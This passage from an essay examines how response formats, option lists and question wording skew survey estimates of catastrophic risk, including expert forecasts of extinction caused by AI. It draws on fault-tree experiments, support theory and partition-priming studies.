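| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
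| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 43,772 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 97,701 |

The estimates are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large answers. The two groups ranked the causes in almost the same order, so the anchor mainly affected how high the answers were. The response format seems to have had the same effect in the institute's surveys.

The examples could still be the main cause of the later fall, even though a factor of two is tiny next to 750,000. People know something about deaths from cancer and murder, which limits how far an anchor can move them, whereas nobody has any experience of human extinction. The table also shows that people greatly understated the differences between causes. Disease killed more than 800,000 times as many people as botulism, but the two groups' estimates implied ratios of only about 200 and 1,100. They overestimated rare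 causes and underestimated common ones. If people treat extinction the same way, their percentage answers are probably too high, though extinction has no known frequency to check them against.

Odds can also mislead the analyst who combines them. If one expert says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a million, averaging the denominators gives about 1 in 500,000, while averaging the probabilities gives about 5%, or 1 in 20.

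### Are experts less affected?

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought the change of format probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, were used to thinking in probabilities.

This is plausible, but the institute had tested the effect only on the public. Another reader accepted that experts' answers would shift less, but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be huge. If answering in odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000, their median of 3% for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 330,000. Having a view beforehand also protects experts less than it seems to. An expert may have arrived at her 5% in conversations where everyone used percentages.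 If she then gives the equivalent of 5% on every scale, she may be converting a number that the percentage scale had already influenced.

Some indirect evidence comes from the 1978 study, which also tested members of the League of Women Voters, whom Lichtenstein and colleagues considered representative of the best-informed citizens in their town. Shown two causes of death, the members picked the more common one 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the students. Asked how many times more common it was, the median member was wrong by a factor of 17.6 and the median student by a factor of 22.5, so being better informed helped only slightly with the numbers. However, the members weren't specialists in mortality, and this part of the study didn't test anchors.

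After the tournament, the institute made low probabilities a separate research topic. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people often treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. The institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about very rare events, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the truth. It was also testing new ways to ask for very small probabilities, and was considering asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a reference risk such as a lightning strike.

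The 1978 results partly support asking for comparisons. When one cause of death was at least ten times as common as another, people judged the ratio more accurately by comparing the two directly than by estimating each separately. For smaller ratios, separate estimates were more accurate. Comparisons may therefore suit catastrophes whose probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, but designers should state the probability of the reference risk, because people can misjudge even large differences. Only 37% of the students knew that lightning killed more people than botulism, although it killed about 50 times as many.

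Stan Pinsent, who commented on the institute's plans, suggested asking for small probabilities in steps. An expert would first choose a band, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it. He also wanted surveys to show people what their answers imply. Someone who puts the extinction risk from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% would see that she had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could change either figure.

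These were proposals, and the problem was still unsolved a year later. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's own estimates might be too high or too low.

### Bins and quantiles

With bins, the designers divide the scale into ranges and the respondent ticks one. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used seven bins to question the audience of a talk that Soares gave at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. For their averages, they counted each answer as the midpoint of its bin:

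| Bin | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

The question came from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*. It included several differently worded questions about extinction, and the researchers could type any number. For this wording, Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers. The mean is higher because some researchers gave figures far above the median. The wording sets no deadline, so the answers aren't comparable with estimates of extinction by 2100.

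The researchers' median of 5% lies on the edge of a bin in the Harvard survey. Someone whose estimate was 5% would tick "5–20%" and be counted as 12.5%, while someone whose estimate was 4.9% would be counted as 2.5%. A person whose estimate was 1 in 15 million would also be counted as 2.5%, which is 375,000 times her estimate. The labels may shift answers too. Someone whose estimate is 3% may dislike ticking a box that includes the word "impossible" and choose the next one up.

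On this scale, a mean near 50% could come from a worried audience or an unsure one. Anyone with no opinion can pick the middle bin, and because the seven midpoints average exactly 50%, a crowd that ticked boxes at random would also have a mean of about 50%. Before the talk, the mean among the 89 people who completed both surveys was 50.5%, and the median answer was the middle bin. These results aren't evidence that they were guessing. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are probably worried already, and by the end a third of the 89 had moved to a higher bin and 7% to a lower one.

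The gap between the audience and the AI researchers can't show how much difference the bins made either. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the two groups were different kinds of people and that the surveys were more than two years apart. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

Designers can instead fix the probabilities and ask for the values, which are called quantiles. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the two formats with 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the dollar-rouble exchange rate on 31 May 2024. In the bin format, people divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the quantile format, they gave five rates, which they were supposed to be 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% sure the actual rate would not exceed.

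In the first and last of five forecasting surveys, each person answered the same two sets of six questions, with the quantile and bin formats swapped the second time. They answered three other sets in the surveys in between. The quantile format was better for identifying good forecasters. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the other two for quantiles, but only 17% for bins. But some people misunderstood the quantile questions and gave values that fell when they should have risen.

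The advantage may be partly due to scoring. Zhu and colleagues used a different scoring rule for each format, and their simulations showed that scores for bins bunch together when the outcome is close to what people expected, which hides differences in skill. Reliability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a person can be consistently wrong.

The five quantiles that surveys usually ask for stop at 95%, so they can miss catastrophes. If an expert saw a 3% chance that AI will cause more than a million deaths by 2030, all five of her answers about the death toll would be below a million. To capture that risk, a survey would have to ask for a 99% or 99.9% quantile, and experts would again have to judge very small probabilities.

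### One hundred points over five levels of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, let experts express uncertainty about how bad the harm would be. For each risk, experts each spread 100 points over five levels of severity (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no further measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would take pragmatic and cost-effective ones.

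The research team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. In the later rounds, experts saw graphs of everyone's answers along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own figures. The form already contained their previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the experts recruited, 214 completed all three rounds. Because experts rated only the risks they knew about, the panels ranged from 34 to 163 people.

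The probabilities of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks are panel means and assume no further measures. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Catastrophic harm, no further measures | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
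| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

These percentages measure something much milder than the extinction estimates above, though they look similar. The top level began at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An expert could put points there for any one of these harms, so a 20% chance of catastrophe from power centralisation needn't involve any deaths.

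The financial threshold for catastrophe was originally $10 billion. The team tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, and learned that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so they would have counted as catastrophic from the start. The team therefore raised the bottom of the top level to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. An expert who expected such a loss had to put her points in the level above or below, and choosing the level above raised her probability of catastrophe.

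Even the higher threshold may not require a disaster. If experts added up losses over the five years, a kind of fraud that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion just by continuing. The thresholds for death and money are also hard to reconcile, since equating a million deaths with $100 billion values each death at $100,000. The team concedes that the descriptions of a level may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. It also says that small changes to the descriptions could push individual risks above or below 10%, which it calls a reference level rather than an objective threshold. The interval for false information already extends below 10%.

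Using points can distort the answer in other ways. An expert who can't tell the five levels apart may split the 100 points about evenly, which puts catastrophe at 20%. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If nine experts give catastrophe 1 point and a tenth gives it 91, the mean is 10%. The team reports that experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

Mean severity is also misleading because it treats the five levels as equally spaced. A risk with all its points on "substantial" harm has a mean of 3, and so does a risk with its points split evenly between "negligible" and "catastrophic". In financial terms, the first would cost between $1 million and $100 million, while the second would have an expected cost of at least $50 billion. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean of 3.49, although the probability of catastrophe is about five percentage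 points higher for dangerous capabilities.

The second set of answers depended on an equally loose description. The team deliberately said little about what "pragmatic" measures would include, because a figure such as a share of national income might have become an anchor, so experts may have imagined different policies. The largest falls were mostly in risks that started high. Experts may have considered those risks easier to reduce, or the probabilities may simply have had further to fall. The team says it can't tell which from its design.

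Comparing the results with other forecasts is difficult for similar reasons. The team cites forecasting tournaments that gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The highest of these is almost 30 times lower than 10%, but the team notes that its definition was more lenient, with a threshold of 1 million deaths compared with 800 million in one of the tournaments. The team's experts were also AI risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting. Some had nominated themselves, and the team accepts that such people may be more worried than other experts. The effects of the definition and the choice of experts can't be separated using the available data.

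The scale hardly worked for one of the 24 risks, the mistreatment of AI systems. None of the study's ten types of harm covered harm to AI systems, if such harm is possible, so the team instructed experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and the team warns readers not to interpret the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

### Words and grades

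Verbal grades let experts answer without giving a number, but they hide differences between the experts' estimates. One expert may put a scenario's probability at 1% and another at 4%, and both may tick "very unlikely". Out of 100 such scenarios, the first would expect one to happen and the second would expect four.

There is evidence that small differences between probabilities can be worth keeping. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored four large tournaments in forecasting world events. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that one team, the Good Judgment Project, studied over a million forecasts from volunteers who gave numerical probabilities. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who led a study of precision in such forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that using words, or scales with too few categories, makes geopolitical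 forecasts less accurate. The most accurate forecasters lose the most information when their forecasts are simplified in this way. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

This is a good argument for asking for numbers, but it may not fully apply to catastrophes. Unlike tournament forecasters, people who estimate the risk of extinction can't learn from results how much precision their judgement supports, so a precise figure may add only noise.

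The end of a graded scale can also make experts appear to agree. In the Delphi study, experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, using five grades and a "don't know" option. The team counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median grade and at least 90% were within one grade of it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met this standard, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The team concludes that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be true, but experts who disagree about how extreme the vulnerability is have no higher grade available, so they give the same rating.

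Experts can also rank risks differently by concern than by estimated severity. The Delphi team asked all the experts which three of the 24 risks worried them most. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of the answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics shared the highest mean severity but was not among the five most common choices. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Besides the format, the difference may reflect who answered, since every expert answered the question about concern but only those who claimed expertise in a risk had rated its severity.

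## Why "other" gets too little probability

Whatever scale a survey uses, an expert can only judge "other" by thinking about what the list leaves out. People do this badly, and some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments about cars.

### A car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. They reprinted the main figures in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

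The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Each branch listed more specific causes, and a seventh branch covered "all other problems". Ninety-three students saw this tree, imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

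Two more groups of students each saw a pruned tree with only three named branches and "all other problems". The psychologists removed the starting system, the ignition system and mischief for 29 students, and the battery, the fuel system and the engine for the other 26. They told every group that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Deleting the ignition branch moves ignition faults into "all other problems" without making them any rarer. The students with the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who saw the tree without the first three branches should therefore have given "all other problems" the sum, 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%.

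| Group | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | If people forgot the removed causes | If "other" absorbed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 44.1% |

The fifth column shows what would happen if people forgot the removed causes and scaled up the remaining options to make 100%. The first group of students gave answers within about one percentage point of those figures. In that group, "all other problems" should have gained 39 points but gained 6, or 16% of the right amount. In the second group, it gained 28% of the right amount. Most of the missing probability went to the causes that were still listed. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from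 26.4% to 43.2%.

The professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, did better than the students. The probability they gave "other" rose by 41% of the correct amount, but it was still less than half of what it should have been. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. These increases may also overstate how well respondents accounted for the missing branches, because answers tend to drift towards equal shares, and cutting the options from seven to four raises an equal share from 14% to 25%.

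A second experiment gave similar results. People who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. If catastrophe surveys work the same way, a short list lowers both the share for "other" and the total risk that experts report.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that when they split one branch of the tree into two, people gave the same causes more weight. Adding detail to some or all of the branches had only small effects. This suggests that giving something its own line on a list matters more than mentioning it in a description. A designer who lists "pandemic from a laboratory accident" and "pandemic from a deliberate attack" separately will probably get a higher total for engineered pandemics than one who mentions both under a single entry. If the answers must add to 100%, the extra points have to come from the remaining entries, including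 "other".

### Three possible explanations

The missing causes may not come to mind. Psychologists call this an effect of availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples of it are easy to recall or imagine. Ambiguous categories could also lower the probability given to "other". Someone who thinks of a corroded wire may count it under the battery, even though the designer would have put it under a branch that was removed. Or people may trust a competent designer to have listed the main causes, in which case a small share for the rest would be a sensible guess.

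Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. To test credibility, they varied how credible the tree's cover story was; to isolate availability, they examined which causes people generated; and to assess ambiguity, they examined how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity adds to the problem where designers can't remove it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like. Dubé-Rioux and Russo had reported in 1988 that professional managers also underestimate "all other" causes, which they too attributed to availability.

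Warning experts that the list is incomplete probably won't help much, because a warning can only correct too much trust in the list. The students and mechanics in the 1978 study had received such a warning.

Ambiguity may be a bigger problem for catastrophes than for cars. A fuel pump is clearly part of the fuel system, but the scenarios in the 2021 survey of AI risk overlapped, so an expert who thought of an unlisted danger could easily have counted it under the nearest named scenario. Trust in the list may also matter more than it did in Russo and Kolzow's study. An expert who recognised the survey's five scenarios as the best-known ones might reasonably have inferred that they included the most likely dangers.

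### Support theory

In the 1990s, psychologists produced a general account of why descriptions change probabilities. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, start from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. "An accidental death" and "a death from a car crash, a fall, a fire or any other accident" are the same event, but the longer description brings more to mind. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

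P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Unpacking means replacing a broad description by several of its parts. If H₁ to Hₙ exclude one another and together cover everything in H, the theory assumes that

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ).

The parts can remind people of cases they had forgotten, or make cases they already had in mind seem more important.

Suppose an expert assumes a catastrophe has happened and judges "other" against three named scenarios. In her mind, nuclear war has 40 units of support, an engineered pandemic has 30 and an AI system out of control has 10, for a total of 80. "Other" has 20, so she gives it 20 / (80 + 20), or 20%. The designers then replace "other" with "a natural pandemic, a supervolcanic eruption, a climate collapse or anything else". The three newly named causes have 10, 6 and 9 units of support and "anything else" has 15, for a total of 40. The group's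 probability is now 40 / (80 + 40), or 33%. The share for nuclear war falls from 40% to 33%, although she has learned nothing new about nuclear war.

Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the designers leave "other" alone but divide nuclear war into an accidental launch, a regional war that escalates and a deliberate first strike, support for nuclear war might rise from 40 to 60. "Other" then falls to 20 / (100 + 20), or 17%. Catastrophe surveys usually describe each named scenario in a sentence or more and the catch-all in a single word, which favours the named scenarios in the same way.

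The theory also predicts a problem when experts judge each scenario separately. Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities for two complementary hypotheses add to 100%, but that their separate probabilities for more than two hypotheses add to more than 100%. When people judge one scenario, they compare it with a vague "something else", which gets less support than its parts would if they were listed. Suppose that "something else" always gets two thirds of the support of its parts. Our expert compares nuclear war, which has 40 units of support, with two thirds of the remaining 60, and gives it 50%. She gives the pandemic 39% and the AI system 14%. The three add to 103%, so subtracting them from 100% leaves a negative share for "other".

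### What happens when professionals unpack

Professionals show the effect too. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports an experiment in which experienced staff from large international accounting firms read information about an audit client and judged how likely certain events were. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its judged likelihood.

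In a search for a missing person, the possibility that the person has left the search area is very close to "other". In one experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches judged a fictional case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first considered scenarios inside it. This supports the theory, but both groups had unpacked something, so part of the difference may come from a lower estimate in the second group. We therefore can't tell how much the five scenarios alone would have raised the probability.

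Unpacking everything at once seems to have much less effect. In *Testing the Nonextensionality of Support Theory*, Kramer (2003) found only slight, statistically insignificant increases when she spelled out all the hypotheses together. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that added detail distorts the answer only when it is uneven. If support for the named scenarios doubles from 80 to 160 and support for "other" doubles from 20 to 40, "other" still gets 20%. That fits the small effect Fischhoff and colleagues found when they added detail to the whole tree. But it doesn't help survey designers much, because nobody can describe unknown dangers as fully as known ones.

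Unpacking can also lower a probability. Hadjichristidis and colleagues found exceptions to the theory in 1999 when they unpacked hypotheses into parts that had little support. Weak examples can draw attention away from the strong ones people would otherwise think of. "A comet impact, a physics experiment that goes wrong or anything else" might get less probability than plain "other", because an expert pictures two very remote dangers and forgets about climate disasters. In the example above, if the support for "other" fell from 20 to 15, its share would drop from 20% to 16%. The examples a designer adds to the catch-all can therefore raise or lower its probability, depending on which ones are chosen.

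### Asking for more causes first

A designer can ask each expert to write down causes missing from the list before dividing 100% among the options, which avoids having to choose the examples for them. If "other" gets too little probability mainly because unlisted causes don't come to mind easily, this should raise its share.

The search planners show that thinking about the leftover possibilities beforehand can make a difference, but they were given five scenarios, and people who have to think of their own may do worse. As indirect evidence, the mechanics had presumably seen most of the removed faults many times, yet without a prompt they raised the probability of "all other problems" by only 41% of the right amount. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of pruned lists, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still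 moved too little probability to "all other problems". Since people don't fully use what they know, a prompt might close part of the remaining gap. It can't remove the part due to ambiguity, because an expert can think of a missing cause and still count it under the wrong heading.

People asked to list causes would probably write down the dramatic and familiar ones. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of causes of death with their coverage in two American newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates of how often each cause kills correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. The coverage may have shaped the estimates, or both may reflect what people find important. Undramatic causes such as diabetes and stomach cancer were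 among those people underestimated most.

Experience also limits what people can imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite research on residents of flood plains, who treated the worst recent flood as roughly the worst that could happen. Experts on catastrophe have no such experience, and may rely on the latest papers and news stories instead. Some of the causes they write down may also belong under an existing entry, as happened in the Oxford survey. Such a cause should add nothing to "other", but it inflates that share if the expert doesn't sort it correctly.

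The exercise could even lower the figure for "other". The title of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* distinguishes how easily examples come to mind from what the examples are, and people might judge by either. An expert who judges by the examples will raise "other" after writing down four good ones. If she judges by ease, and the fourth took her ten minutes, she may conclude that the fixed list was nearly complete. Asking for one or two causes may therefore be safer than asking for as many as possible.

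Writing a vivid account of an unlisted catastrophe could also lead an expert to give "other" too much probability. Similarly, when researchers on recombinant DNA publicly discussed the remote danger that new organisms might escape, the public debate grew more and more alarmed, until many people seemed to forget that the danger was hypothetical.

To test the remedy properly, researchers would need one group with a full list, one with a pruned list, and one with the same pruned list and a request for further causes. The remedy works if the third group's answer for "other" is closer to the figure implied by the first group's answers than the second group's is. Researchers could run this test with experts on AI scenarios as easily as on cars.

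### From cars to catastrophes

"Too little" here means less than people give when they see a longer list. Fischhoff and colleagues took the 46.8% from students who saw the full tree, not from repair records, which could have revealed the true rate of ignition faults. Their experiment therefore shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. Listing six branches may have made people exaggerate some of them, in which case the right figure for "all other problems" would lie somewhere between 14.0% and 46.8%. The same test could be run for catastrophes, even though nobody can look up the true share of unlisted ones, because it only compares the answers of two groups.

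The shortfall may be larger for catastrophes. In the 1978 study, people estimated frequencies by dividing up 100 delayed trips, whereas experts in catastrophe surveys usually estimate the probability of a single event. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of separate judgements exceeds 100% by more when people estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies. Mechanics also presumably learn something about how common faults are from the cars they repair, while specialists in extinction get no such feedback.

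Engineers have overlooked causes of failure in systems they designed. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Slovic and colleagues list these cases and others in which experts forgot human error or were slow to notice gradual damage. Fire and pressure loss were familiar dangers, but the engineers had missed how one part of the system would affect another. A survey that lists catastrophes one by one may overlook combinations in the same way.

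People are also generally overconfident. An expert who gives "other" 1% is 99% sure that any catastrophe would come from the list. In one experiment on causes of death, people who put the odds of being right at 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time.

On the other hand, respondents who study catastrophes may think more about what a list leaves out than students do about what is missing from a car tree. The median for "other" in the 2021 survey was 20%, while the students with the full car tree gave it only 7.8%. Those respondents may already have allowed for much of what was missing. Also, every mechanic knew about the ignition system and could have remembered it with a little help when it was left out of the diagram, but some missing dangers have never occurred to anyone, so no prompt can bring them to mind.

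The mechanics' answer was about half of what it should have been, but this does not justify doubling the 20% to 40%, because the size of their error depended on how much the psychologists had removed. If they had removed only mischief, "all other problems" should have risen from 6.0% to 8.5%, and even a mechanic who forgot about mischief would have been only about two points too low. Correcting a catastrophe survey this way would require knowing how much probability the missing scenarios deserve.

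## How the number of options pulls answers towards equal shares

The share people give to "other" also depends on how many options are listed with it. A longer list can remind people of causes they had forgotten, but the number of options affects their answers even if the list reminds them of nothing new.

### Starting from an equal split

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split across the options the question names. They suggest that people start from this equal split, which they call an ignorance prior, and then adjust it too little towards what they believe.

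Fox and Clemen ran five studies. Two showed the pull towards equal shares, both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. In another two, the pull was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. In the last, leading experts in decision analysis also showed it, even though designing such questions is part of their profession. Fox and Clemen also argue that the usual explanations of the fault-tree results, such as forgotten causes and ambiguous categories, can't fully account for what they found.

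A simple formula captures the idea:

judged probability = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × b

Here n is the number of options, b is the person's underlying belief, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (she states her belief) to 1 (she gives every option an equal share). Suppose w is 0.5, and compare an expert who believes that "other" deserves 40% with one who believes it deserves 5%:

| Options on the list | Equal share | Answer if she believes 40% | Answer if she believes 5% |
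|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 27.5% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 28.3% | 10.8% |
| 11 | 9.1% | 24.5% | 7.0% |

The rows assume that the extra options only divide up the listed scenarios, so "other" covers the same dangers each time. The pull lowers any belief above the equal share and raises any belief below it, so on a list of six, experts who think unlisted dangers are important give "other" too low a probability, and those who think they hardly matter give it too high a probability.

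Equal shares are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the options, but their size depends on how many options the designer lists. If the designer turns a list of four into a list of five by splitting nuclear war into accidental and deliberate war, an equal split gives "other" 20% instead of 25%, though "other" covers the same dangers. Changes of this kind need not all be mistakes. Ergin (2007) describes a theory of decisions in which a person's beliefs depend on which events the description lists. One interpretation is that she had not foreseen some of them, in which case she learns something from the longer list.

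The pull towards equal shares explains only part of the car fault tree results. Under the formula, no average can be lower than w/n. Students who saw the full tree, which had seven options, gave mischief an average of 5.1%, so w was at most 0.36. A pull of that strength would have left "all other problems" at about 35% on the pruned tree, but students gave it 14.0%, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

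### How wording alone suggests a partition

People can also divide up the possibilities without seeing a list. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), and answers to it leaned towards one half. The second suggests seven, one for each day, and answers to it leaned towards one seventh.

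The original samples were small. For a question about a job applicant, 32 people saw the yes-or-no wording and 41 saw the other, and their medians were 40% and 23%. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They assigned each person at random to one of the wordings and had everyone answer all the questions:

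| Event | Equal share suggested by each wording | Mean, yes-or-no wording | Mean, "which one" wording | Cohen's d in 2025 | Cohen's d in 2003 | Implied w in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.25 | 0.55* | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse title against six other teams | 50% or 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.15 | 0.55* | 0.08 |
| IBM rises more than 29 other stocks | 50% or 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.08 | 0.55* | 0.04 |
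| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

*One figure for all three questions.

Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. All the effects were smaller than in 2003, and the one for IBM was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For lacrosse, a comparison of ranks showed a difference but a comparison of means did not.

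The last column applies the formula, dividing the difference between the means by the difference between the equal shares. For the job offer, that is 12.4 points divided by 40. The calculation assumes that everyone adopted the partition their wording suggested, but clearly not everyone did. Of the people who saw the yes-or-no question about Sunday, 34% still answered within five points of one seventh, and only 19% within five points of one half. These figures may therefore understate the pull on people who did adopt the suggested partition.

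The job question most resembles an expert survey, because people had evidence to use. They knew the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants, and they read excerpts from a letter that called this applicant bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The wording still changed the mean by 12 points.

In Ding and Feldman's study, wording made little difference when people chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM rose the most. The bet was chosen by 21% of those who saw one wording and 24% of those who saw the other. In Fox and Rottenstreich's 2003 study, the figures for a similar bet were 23% and 11%. But Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed amount, which gave people less reason to think about the odds.

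Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies supported the original claim. They had to decide after seeing the data how to count one study, in which two of the three questions succeeded. FORRT's replication atlas records the outcome as mixed. For surveys that ask for probabilities, the five estimates matter more than the failed bet, and they support a real but modest effect that varies greatly between questions.

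"How likely is it that AI will cause the catastrophe?" suggests two possibilities, that it will or that it won't, while "How likely is it that the cause of the catastrophe will be AI?" suggests as many causes as the respondent can think of. A survey designer could easily write either version without noticing the difference.

Conditional questions have a similar problem. Fox argues in *Partition-Edit-Count* that people answer them by dividing up the possibilities, crossing out those that the condition rules out, and counting the rest. A respondent told to assume a catastrophe might cross out "no catastrophe", count six remaining options and start from one in six for each. As this account predicts, people's answers in experiments changed with irrelevant information, small differences in wording and the way events were grouped.

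### Do money or ranges help?

The pull towards equal shares seems to persist even when people lose money by misjudging probabilities. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) found it in a two-hour laboratory market and in a field experiment of several weeks on basketball and World Cup football. They also found signs of it in markets where traders bet on economic statistics, and in horse racing data covering 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, bettors thought long shots had a better chance of winning in smaller fields.

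A long shot's actual chance of winning is higher against fewer rivals, so the racing result is reliable only if the analysis adequately allows for this. The experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how the outcomes were divided. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that any one of their four studies might have another explanation, but argue that no single alternative explains all four.

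*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. The number of options still affected their answers, even though a person who knows nothing about an event could answer "between 0% and 100%" however many options there were.

### What the 2021 averages can tell us

In the 2021 survey of AI scenarios, the means for the five named scenarios were all close to the equal share of 16.7%. This could have happened because everyone was unsure and wrote something near 16.7% for each scenario, or because most people had firm but conflicting views and each scenario had about the same amount of support.

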